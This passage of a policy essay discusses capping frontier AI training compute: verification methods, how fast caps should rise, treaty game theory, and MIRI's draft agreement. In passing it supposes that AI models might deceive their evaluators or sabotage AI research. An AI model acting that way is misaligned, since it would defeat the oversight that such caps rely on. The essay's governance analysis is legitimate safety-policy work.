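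Most of the parts still need work. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, and nobody has yet built the trusted clusters. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches a system that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing private data. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft, written to get experts to point out its mistakes.

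### Limits on connections between chips

Verifiers could also slow the connections between racks of chips to make large training runs impractical, instead of trying to recognise them. This would hurt training much more than serving customers, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model during ordinary training, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send and receive text. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update at one byte per parameter is 10¹² bytes. At 10 million bytes per second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send it.

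Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits of this kind. One is Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Such limits suit those assumptions because checking them exposes almost no secrets. An inspector can see that the fast cables are missing and can measure the traffic on the remaining ones without reading it.

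Researchers have been developing training methods that need less communication, which weakens the limit. If a developer compressed its updates a hundredfold, each would take about 17 minutes to send. If the racks worked for five minutes between updates, training would take roughly four times as long but would still be feasible. It is unclear how well such methods work with thousands of racks and the largest models, so nobody can confidently predict how much a given limit would slow a frontier run.

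Soft caps pose a further difficulty because they have to leave room for legal training. A regulator could let chips communicate quickly within groups of a fixed size and only slowly between groups. A group of 29,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, but it could complete twice as much in 200 days, so somebody would still have to track how long each training run lasts.

### Hardware that enforces the limit

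Chips could be built to enforce the rules. In one design, each chip needs a licence, a signed digital message that permits a certain number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another. The developer can load the licence by hand, so the chip needn't be connected to the internet. A licence limits how much a chip computes without revealing what it computes. However, a regulator that issued enough licences for ordinary business would also have issued enough for a forbidden training run, unless it could tell how the chips were working together.

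A more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would place secure devices next to the chips to examine the data passing between them. These devices could let the developer prove that a run had stayed below the limit without showing anybody the model. All sides could inspect the design, and its owners could update the rules as the cap changed. This would be close to ideal for a soft cap, since the authority could raise the limit by issuing a new rule.

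No such system is ready to deploy. Baker and colleagues think some of these devices could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. Features inside the chip could show its work even more clearly, but each country would have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't hidden a back door, and owners might have to replace millions of older chips.

Enforcement hardware also creates a danger that passive sensors don't, because whoever controls the licences could shut down the data centres of a rival or a domestic opponent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That protects against one government acting alone, but if every party has to agree, a government can also block enforcement against itself.

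### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret training run needs engineers, electricians, suppliers and managers, and any of them might talk. Suppose that each person who knows about it has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

With 20 people, it is only 18 percent. A government could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, which would make the chances much lower and no longer independent. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of these methods unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Automation makes the problem worse because AI agents take over work that once needed a large team.

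Whistleblower programmes can begin quickly. Whistleblowers need a safe way to report, protection and perhaps a reward, and they can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as a plan to move chips next month. To protect legitimate secrets, the rules could let staff report only violations of the cap, and only to the verifier. Inspectors can also interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers, though Baker and colleagues warn that any future improvement in lie detection could be abused.

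National intelligence agencies already watch foreign data centres without needing the other side's permission. Their evidence is harder to use in an agreement, because an agency may lose its source if it explains how it learned of a hidden site, and other countries may not believe it without that explanation. The evidence is most useful as a reason to request an inspection.

### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

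Most of these tools are designed for rivals who distrust one another. The plan that companies could adopt soonest relies on records and auditors. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, or VCAD, as the way to check their 15 percent cap on research compute. It has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how long it took, and the code and data or the model that it used. If an AI agent launched the job, the record points to that agent.
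2. **Classification.** AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs according to whether they help to make AI more capable. The company converts its different chips to a common unit and estimates how much of its computing power was idle.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, an estimate of its error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it says does not advance capabilities.
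4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Larsen and Dean's example, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to safeguards, and most of the rest is idle. The public sees only figures like these, while the auditor sees much more, including some transcripts. The log leaves out conversations that the company has agreed with a customer not to keep. This protects privacy but makes those jobs harder for the auditor to classify.

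Larsen and Dean argue that the basic version would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. Nobody has tested this on a real company, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail. They also want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial reports. Executives who could face those penalties would have a reason to check the numbers themselves.

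An error of 6 percent matters much less for a limit on the share of compute than for a limit on the size of a run. If the error is 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent, which is still far below 64 percent. But for a company with a million chips, 6 percent is equivalent to 60,000 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, twice a cap of 10²⁶. They would take about 16 months to reach 10²⁷. Disclosures this accurate could therefore be enough to verify a high cap on training compute, but a lower cap would need additional checks aimed at single large runs.

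Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI needs something like these disclosures, including plans based on safeguards. A company that has not met a safety requirement must stop the restricted work, and the auditor has to know that it isn't continuing on other chips. This applies to a soft cap too, because an authority that refuses to raise the limit relies on the developer not to exceed it anyway. Lifland notes that auditors have to check both that the visible compute matches the claimed allocation and that no compute is hidden. A company's own logs help mainly with the first check. Embedded evaluators could help with both, since they can ask engineers about jobs or machines that seem to be missing.

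### What remains hard

The most obvious gap is small training runs. Baker and colleagues deliberately cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so that ordinary businesses and universities escape surveillance. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 290 chips is well below that threshold. Verifying a low cap would require a much more intrusive system than the six layers and would affect far more people.

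Training runs split across many sites are a related problem. A developer could train across 29 sites of 10,000 chips each and have the same computing power as at a single site of 290,000. Moving updates between sites would slow training, and 29 sites would need more staff, suppliers and power connections, which somebody could notice. But each site would be much closer to the size at which satellite detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training with little communication to make any given limit harder to maintain, and their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards.

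On declared chips, permitted and forbidden work can look almost identical. Generating a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning looks like serving customers, and may take up much of the compute. Whether these attempts count towards the cap depends on what the developer does with them afterwards, perhaps on different chips and months later. The same is true of text that a large model writes to train a smaller one. A rule such as Aguirre's, which counts all the compute behind a model, therefore needs trustworthy records of where training data came from, which power meters cannot provide.

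Research on better methods is harder to detect than any of this. A researcher can test an idea with an experiment of 10²² FLOP, which takes three of the chips in the example about 100 days. Inspectors have almost no chance of finding three chips through chip registers or satellites. If the idea works, it may halve the compute needed for a dangerous model, which would make every hidden site twice as useful. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work, on the theory that a secret project needs experts and their absence elsewhere can be noticed. That might reveal a large project, but it means watching people instead of machines, and it will reveal less as AI systems do more of the research.

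## How far and how fast the cap should rise

Even with good evidence of safety, the authority has to decide how much to raise the cap, how long to wait before the next increase, whether every developer may use the new limit, and what to do if a larger model turns out to be dangerous. Regular small increases are generally safer than a long freeze followed by a large increase, because developers accumulate chips and methods during a freeze and can use them all at once when it ends. People in the field call this accumulation an overhang.

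### Overhang and the size of a step

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also the largest run any developer can afford today, and that affordable compute triples every year. If the authority holds the cap for three years and then removes it, developers can go straight to

10²⁶ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Raising the cap from 10²⁶ to 2.7 × 10²⁷ in one step is a 27-fold jump, to a size far beyond anything evaluators have examined. If the authority instead triples the cap every year, developers reach the same size after three years, but evaluators can test models at 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ on the way and stop the process if either fails.

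The yearly steps cause no delay unless a test fails, because the cap rises as fast as developers' budgets. They suit people who mainly want larger models to be tested, but anyone who wants more time has to accept some overhang or find a way to slow the growth in compute as well.

Tripling is close to what forecasters assume. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a model in which compute grows by about 180 percent a year, or 2.8 times, which would make the jump 22-fold. The model keeps this growth rate fixed regardless of AI progress, which ronbodkin thinks is reasonable for about two years unless the market crashes.

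It is less clear whether compute would keep growing under a cap, since nobody has capped frontier training before. Chips also earn money by serving customers, so companies would have a reason to keep buying them, and could switch them to training once the cap rose. The AI Futures Project worries that an international deal would leave a lot of compute unused for AI research, which could make progress very fast if the deal collapsed. But companies have been restarting nuclear plants to supply data centres because they expect AI to keep growing, and a long cap that investors believed in would presumably reduce such spending. A soft cap might reduce it less than a hard cap, because investors would expect a soft cap to rise.

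Better algorithms can add to the overhang. Joe Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, which amounts to a gain of about 23-fold over three years. If the cap stays at the same number of FLOP, developers use the better algorithms straight away and little builds up. But if the regulator keeps lowering the cap to stop models from becoming more capable, the gains accumulate, and developers can use them together with the extra chips once the cap is removed.

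| Yearly growth in compute | Jump after 3 years, cap fixed in FLOP | Jump after 3 years, cap lowered to offset algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23 times |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 76 times |
| 2 times | 8 times | 180 times |
| 3 times | 27 times | 610 times |

The last column is very uncertain. The estimate's 95 percent range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which puts the gain over three years between 6 and 150 times. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, although AI systems that do research could speed up progress.

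The regulator can release an overhang gradually. In the first example, after the three-year freeze, developers can afford 27 times the cap and their budgets are still tripling every year. If the regulator then triples the cap every six months, the cap catches up in another three years, after six steps with a chance to test at each. This works only while the cap is in force. If a new government repeals it or a treaty breaks down, developers can make the whole jump at once. The longer the freeze, the worse such a collapse would be, which is a good reason not to let a soft cap fall far behind what developers can afford unless the evidence requires it.

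Carlsmith reaches a similar view through a different argument. He would prefer a series of checks, with safety standards that apply again at each new level of development and a realistic way for developers to meet them. He thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes as before.

### Simultaneous training runs

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* argues that developers will all start training at about the same time whenever the cap rises. The cap has to rise in distinct steps, because researchers need time to study models of one size before anyone trains larger ones, and companies that want profits will start training as soon as it rises. Their models will therefore be ready for testing at roughly the same time too.

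Models that arrive together put a heavy load on evaluators. If each model needs a team of 12 for six months, five arriving at once need 60 assessors, whereas five spread evenly over the year would need 30. The post suggests that staff could alternate between designing tests and applying them, which would keep them employed all year. But this wouldn't reduce the number needed at the peak, and METR and Apollo have teams of only six at the companies they assess.

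Simultaneous runs also produce several untested models of a new size at once. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster before testing is complete, the chance that at least one of five does is 4.9 percent. Letting one developer go first would keep the risk at 1 percent until that model had passed its tests. However, a safe model from one company is limited evidence about another company's methods, and going first would be a large commercial advantage. An authority could reduce that advantage by rotating which company goes first and barring that company from selling its model until its rivals have had their turn.

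The limit could instead rise a little every month. At 9.6 percent a month, it would triple in a year, and developers would have less reason to start training runs on the same day, so evaluators could spread out their work. But the limit would keep rising while models were trained and tested. If training takes three months and testing takes six, the limit will have risen about 2.3-fold since the start of the latest run that evaluators have finished testing. That gap is smaller than a threefold step, but when a bad result arrived, several companies might already be training larger models. A monthly rise would therefore need a rule that stops the increases, and perhaps the runs in progress, as soon as a serious problem appears.

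### Lowering the cap again

Suppose the authority raises the cap from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then finds that models of the new size deceive their evaluators. It can lower the cap again to prevent more such runs, but the existing models will still be on the companies' servers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that even unreleased models can be misused or stolen. The authority therefore needs the power to stop companies from using a model and, in bad cases, to make them delete the weights.

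Officials can get a model withdrawn quickly, as they did in June 2026, but they can't recall a stolen copy or make researchers forget the methods they learned while building it. Customers also come to depend on a model, so a company will resist withdrawing one already in use much more than delaying one it hasn't built yet.

The law could make increases easier to reverse by having each one expire after, say, a year unless the evidence still supports it. Developers would then have to keep showing that the higher limit is safe, and officials would not have to win a political fight to lower it. This might also help developers, because an authority that can undo an increase has less reason to refuse one in a doubtful case. But a short expiry period could encourage companies to rush through large training runs before the limit fell.

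### Waiting periods and evidence

A government could also slow development by making companies wait for a fixed time, regardless of test results. Amodei, for example, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors. His company, Anthropic, waits only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company.

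*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published nineteen days before Amodei's proposal, set out a similar rule in more detail. A developer would regularly save checkpoints during training and send an auditor a hash of each, so that nobody could later swap the weights. For a minimum number of days after filing a checkpoint's hash, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory, take longer to appear in more capable models.

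The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a particular incident, for example if an improved model could stop another model that was already causing damage.

Under annawang's rule, a developer could go on training during the wait, and so could create a much larger model without showing that it was safe to do so. annawang considered blocking further training but decided against it, because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing and methods would build up into an overhang. These are fair reasons for leaving training out of a rule that applies many times during a single run, but they count for less against a soft cap, which applies once, before the run begins.

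Some safety policies delay only a model's public release, which may do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless development and internal use are delayed too. Otherwise, a company could use its best model to build a better one while the public and most researchers had no experience with either.

Fixed waits delay superintelligence by less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI system they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

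In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a simpler estimate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and all progress stops during each wait, a 14-day wait for each generation gains 84 days in total. He considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks that a company on track to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors do not. His estimate is more than twice Gould and Bostock's, mainly because of his generous assumption that all progress stops during the waits.

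A much longer wait has other advantages. The AI Futures Project says its suggested nine-month lag, which resembles the one in SB 27, would delay when AI systems become able to sabotage AI research. The public would probably also get each model before the developer could use it for research. And the lag would do little harm if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that a runaway process is coming have less reason to oppose the lag.

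The main strength of a fixed wait is that it doesn't depend on judgements of whether a model is safe, which may be poor. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects decisions to rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy pressure to approve, and companies to continue dangerously with official endorsement. Westover also compares safety-case-based pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

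The cliff analogy works best against schemes that block only the release of a model. A cap on training applies before the model exists and can leave a margin for error. The worry about pressure is harder to answer, since a soft cap depends on evaluators who are willing to refuse to lift it. But a fixed wait ends on schedule even if evaluators find something alarming on the last day, and anyone with the power to extend it will also have to judge the evidence.

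Combining a minimum wait after each increase with a requirement for evidence would be better than either alone. The wait would prevent companies from rushing the evaluators, and the evidence would determine whether the cap then rose. Leicht (2026) makes a similar argument in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He distinguishes between limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress, and he thinks that pacing AI sustainably means combining all three in sequence.

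### Does delay make AI safer?

The argument for holding the cap down has three premises:

1. The cap postpones dangerous models.
2. People use the extra time to reduce the danger.
3. Developers outside the cap don't use the time to do something worse.

The time a cap gains depends on how well it holds. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developers stopped and algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a rogue project with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled compute, and tightened its limits as algorithms improved, could be reasonably confident of gaining at least a few years. He doubts that it could gain decades, because algorithmic research is hard to monitor and the surveillance needed to stop it would itself be frightening.

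Whether people would use the time well depends partly on when they get it. Amodei, who favours slowing down now but not in 2023, compares studying that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not yet act coherently as agents, deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks.

This is a good argument for slowing AI development later rather than earlier, but it doesn't establish when to start. Models in 2028 will presumably be even more informative than today's, and also more dangerous. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by about the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now. Starting early gains more time with weaker AI systems, which is probably less useful for safety than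 time with stronger ones. But a government that waits for the ideal moment may change its mind or recognise the moment too late, and starting early would give regulators practice.

Estimates of how much a short delay could achieve also differ widely. Amodei believes that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping with the research. If he is right, a soft cap with a strict condition would have to stay in place for most of that time.

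Anthropic's recent delay gives some idea of what a company might do with extra time. According to The Straits Times, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following. This is real effort, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain. A company that slowed down only because the law required it might instead spend the time preparing data and methods for its next large run.

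The extra time could be useful even if alignment research went badly. Leicht thinks slower progress would help people who defend computer systems catch up before the next generation of models, and would help legislators, who struggle when models are replaced faster than bills can pass. A limit on speed serves these purposes without any safety evidence, but it reduces the risk of losing control of a model only if somebody uses the time to find a solution.

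A single company can't gain much time alone because its rivals would catch up. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A cap on every company in a country would address competition from domestic rivals but not foreign ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up, so a purely American cap could probably hold the frontier still for only about that long without giving up the lead.

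Leicht's earlier essay, *Press Play to Continue*, argues that a pause could leave the world worse off when development resumed. According to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, the essay treats a pause as a fresh draw from all the ways AI development could go. It holds that the present situation is better than average because there is little spare compute, several developers compete, and liberal democracies control the supply of chips, so a new draw would probably be worse.

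The summary disputes much of this. A pause would not change everything at random, since the same companies and factories would mostly still be there a year later. But some of the advantages could fade, and spare compute would almost certainly build up during a long halt if companies kept buying chips. A soft cap that rises in small steps avoids much of this problem. Leicht himself supports pacing, because it lets a government choose how fast AI develops instead of stopping it and starting again.

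### Lifting too early and never lifting

Raising the cap too early could cause an irreversible disaster, but never raising it would deprive people of any benefits that only larger models could provide. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Under a cap, people could still use existing models for medical research and build specialised systems below the limit. But Carlsmith suspects that relying on safer, narrower AI would mean giving up more than its advocates hope.

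Carlsmith offers a rough way to compare the two errors. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than a threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The threshold depends on how much weight one gives to people alive today and to future generations. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of research would easily reduce the risk by that much per year, but decades of research might not sustain that rate.

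Suppose that the risk from building superintelligence now is 20 percent, and that a year's delay reduces it by 4 percentage points, the next year's by 2, the next by 1, and so on, halving each time. Delay is worthwhile for three years if each year's reduction must exceed the death rate of 0.75 percent, and for six if it must exceed only the 0.1 percent risk to civilisation. After six years the risk is still about 12 percent, and it will never fall below that, because the reductions add up to only 8 points.

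This creates a problem for a soft cap with a fixed standard. If the law required the risk to be below 1 percent, the cap would never rise in this example, even though the calculated best wait is six years at most. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would accept only a formal proof or an overwhelming consensus, because each further year of waiting also has downsides. He also describes work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that delaying more than a few years is generally not worthwhile for them. In Bostrom's model this holds even if the initial risk is 99 percent, because the result depends on how quickly the risk falls.

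Most people would be uncomfortable going ahead with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, for some good reasons. Research progress is not as smooth as in the example, and a breakthrough in the tenth year might remove most of the remaining risk. Superintelligence might also create new dangers rather than eliminate the old ones. But the other risks could grow during a delay, for example if weaker AI systems made it easier to create a pandemic. A regulator could keep a strict standard and still take the risks of delay seriously by regularly publishing an estimate of how fast the risk from superintelligence is falling. Legislators could then decide openly whether to relax the standard, instead of leaving officials to relax it quietly by interpreting the evidence generously.

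Raising the cap too early is harder to correct than raising it too late, which favours caution when the evidence is unclear. The case for waiting weakens the longer the cap stays in place, because a hidden project could eventually match the most capable permitted models with one that nobody had tested.

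## Why international agreement is thought necessary

Most people who propose soft caps want several countries to adopt one together, because they doubt that a single country would keep a cap while others carried on. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If one country caps training, its developers can move their largest runs abroad, and foreign developers can carry on as before.
2. The country with the cap therefore loses ground to the others.
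3. A government that expects to lose ground will not adopt a cap, or will soon drop it.
4. So a lasting cap needs an agreement among the states that matter.

The premises are more convincing over several years than over several months. Whether governments would drop a cap also depends on how they think a race would end.

### Training abroad

Moving a large training run abroad is difficult. The successor model in the earlier example needs 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 70,000 chips 100 days. Its developer would have to find that many free chips in a country without a cap, and the developer's home government could forbid the move. Aguirre's plan, for instance, would cover any company that does business in the United States.

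Foreign developers not bound by the cap are a bigger problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

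A six-month lead over foreign rivals leaves very little time for alignment research, but it is much longer than many safety tests take. If developers could meet the condition for lifting a national cap in three months, the cap would be lifted before any rival caught up. Foreign competition becomes a serious objection when the evidence takes years to gather, as supporters of strict conditions generally expect.

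### Losing ground

The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic cap would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. These companies distil American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they may also steal both. In August 2026 the group put the raw American lead at four to eight months, but it expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

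These estimates imply that, without new American advances to follow, Chinese developers would progress at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed, making four to eight months' worth of progress in 12 months. This inference is rough because it assumes that the American lead is now steady, but it suggests that the United States would lose ground much more slowly than a simple comparison of the two countries would indicate.

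The same group sees other reasons for the United States to start alone. China might adopt limits of its own because it also wants AI development to be safe, and American officials would gain experience they could use in a later agreement. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again.

All this gains perhaps a year. Once Chinese developers reached the frontier, they would have nobody left to copy, but they would also no longer be behind, so an American cap would then give them the lead. The AI Futures Project accepts this and thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

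The option to speed up again also fits badly with a soft cap. If the government relaxed its limit on risk because China had accelerated, as the group suggests, the cap could rise without any new evidence of safety, which is also the flaw in the first stage of Aguirre's plan.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows why a government might break a cap that it wants everyone to keep. Two states each choose whether to keep to the cap or exceed it. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other faces the same choice.

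| | The other holds | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each state scores one point more by racing than by holding to the cap, whatever the other state does. So both race and score 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each have scored if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections can change the result. Suppose that the two states agree to hold, and that each would detect a breach by the other in time with probability p. Detection returns both to racing, so a cheat gets 1 if the other state catches it and 4 otherwise. On average, cheating is worth

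4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

Holding to the cap is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 3p, where p is the chance of being caught, so holding is better when p exceeds 1/3. Verifiers could probably catch cheating that often with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because 290,000 chips are hard to hide. But the threshold rises with the value a state places on winning the race alone. If that value is 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9p, and p has to exceed 78 percent.

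This calculation also assumes that each state expects the other to hold. A state that holds while the other cheats gets 1 if it notices in time and 0 if it doesn't, which averages p. If it thinks the other will hold with probability q, then holding is worth 3q + p(1 − q) and cheating is worth (4 − 3p)q + (1 − q). Holding is better when

q > (1 − p) ÷ 2p

If p is 40 percent, a state has to be at least 75 percent confident in the other before it will hold. If p is 90 percent, 6 percent confidence is enough. Good verification therefore makes it reasonable to cooperate with a government one deeply distrusts, which is roughly the situation between the United States and China.

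Penalties can partly make up for poor detection. If sanctions reduced the payoff for detected cheating from 1 to −2, keeping to the cap would be better than cheating once the probability of detection, p, exceeded 1/6.

So far the race has had a winner, but many supporters of a cap think that everyone might lose. Suppose both states believe that a race, even by one of them, has a probability d of ending in a catastrophe worth −10 to each. Racing alone is then worth

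4(1 − d) − 10d = 4 − 14d

This is less than 3 once d exceeds about 7 percent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. A government that believed the risk was above 7 percent would have no reason to cheat on a partner that was keeping to the cap, even if nobody was watching. But it might still race if it expected the other to, because it would face the danger anyway and would rather not lose the race as well. Two governments that both feared the risk this much would still need a way to reassure each other that they would not race.

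The result is different if racing is disastrous only when both states do it, perhaps because a lone racer could be more careful. Suppose both states get −10 if both race, while a lone racer still gets 4. A state's threat to resume racing if it catches the other cheating is no longer believable, because it would rather come second and get 0. Something else, such as sanctions or sabotage, would have to deter cheating.

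The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts d at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent, the second still gains from cheating, and only inspections and penalties will stop it. According to Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

The payoffs are invented, and governments sometimes restrict their own companies without waiting for a rival to do the same. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but that restriction lasted only 19 days, and a cap lasting years would be much harder to accept.

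### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their paper includes a draft agreement of fifteen articles. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which they think might take decades. The draft sets different rules for different amounts of training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
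| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

The 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example is at 60 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had openly released the weights of many of them. No treaty could stop people from using the released models, so the draft treaty limits how much further anyone may train them.

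Earlier treaties have also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, of which they would initially be the only members. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Council decisions would require consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would join partly to get hardware, since members could buy AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while requests from non-members would be refused by default.

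A limit on FLOP would not be enough by itself, because developers could keep improving their algorithms. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than about steady progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance about sevenfold, a gain that would take roughly two years at the usual rate of progress. After enough such advances, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers.

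The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

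A member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this does not resolve the complaint, the council can order an inspection, and the member must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council can also call for sanctions or require a member to give up hardware.

However, these steps cannot work against China or the United States, the two countries that matter most, because an inspection needs the council's consensus and each could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country gather its own intelligence and receive all of the technical body's information about compliance. But a country convinced that the other was cheating still could not get the council to act.

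As a last resort, the draft lets any member act alone to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and the other members agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues point to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

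The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limit aims at superintelligence. In principle, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth the size of the one in the earlier example, could therefore justify an airstrike. The rules on proportionality make this unlikely, but a country that never joined would have good reason to object to these rules. Between nuclear powers, a right to bomb each other's data centres may deter cheating, but it may also start a war.

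A member may leave with 12 months' notice if it first hands over or disables its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. These terms are much stricter than usual, and a state determined to leave might refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

### Does the draft have an exit?

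Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to end eventually. They suggest that the conditions for lifting them might include an alignment field with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build it. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power first. In their six-stage outline of how events might unfold, the world solves these problems in the fifth stage and builds superintelligence in the sixth.

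Some supporters of Plan A object that this is not a real exit, mainly because the agreement would slow the research needed to end it. Alignment researchers learn most from capable models and increasingly use them as assistants, but the draft would stop new large models and restrict much of machine learning. These supporters think a halt could last thirty years and leave researchers little better prepared than when it began.

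Defenders reply that the council could raise the limits as soon as someone produced a credible safety case, and that writing detailed conditions now would be guesswork. The technical body can already make exceptions for safety evaluations, and it could provide more compute to researchers who showed they needed it. On this reading, the agreement and Plan A would lead to much the same arrangement, in which an international body approves each step.

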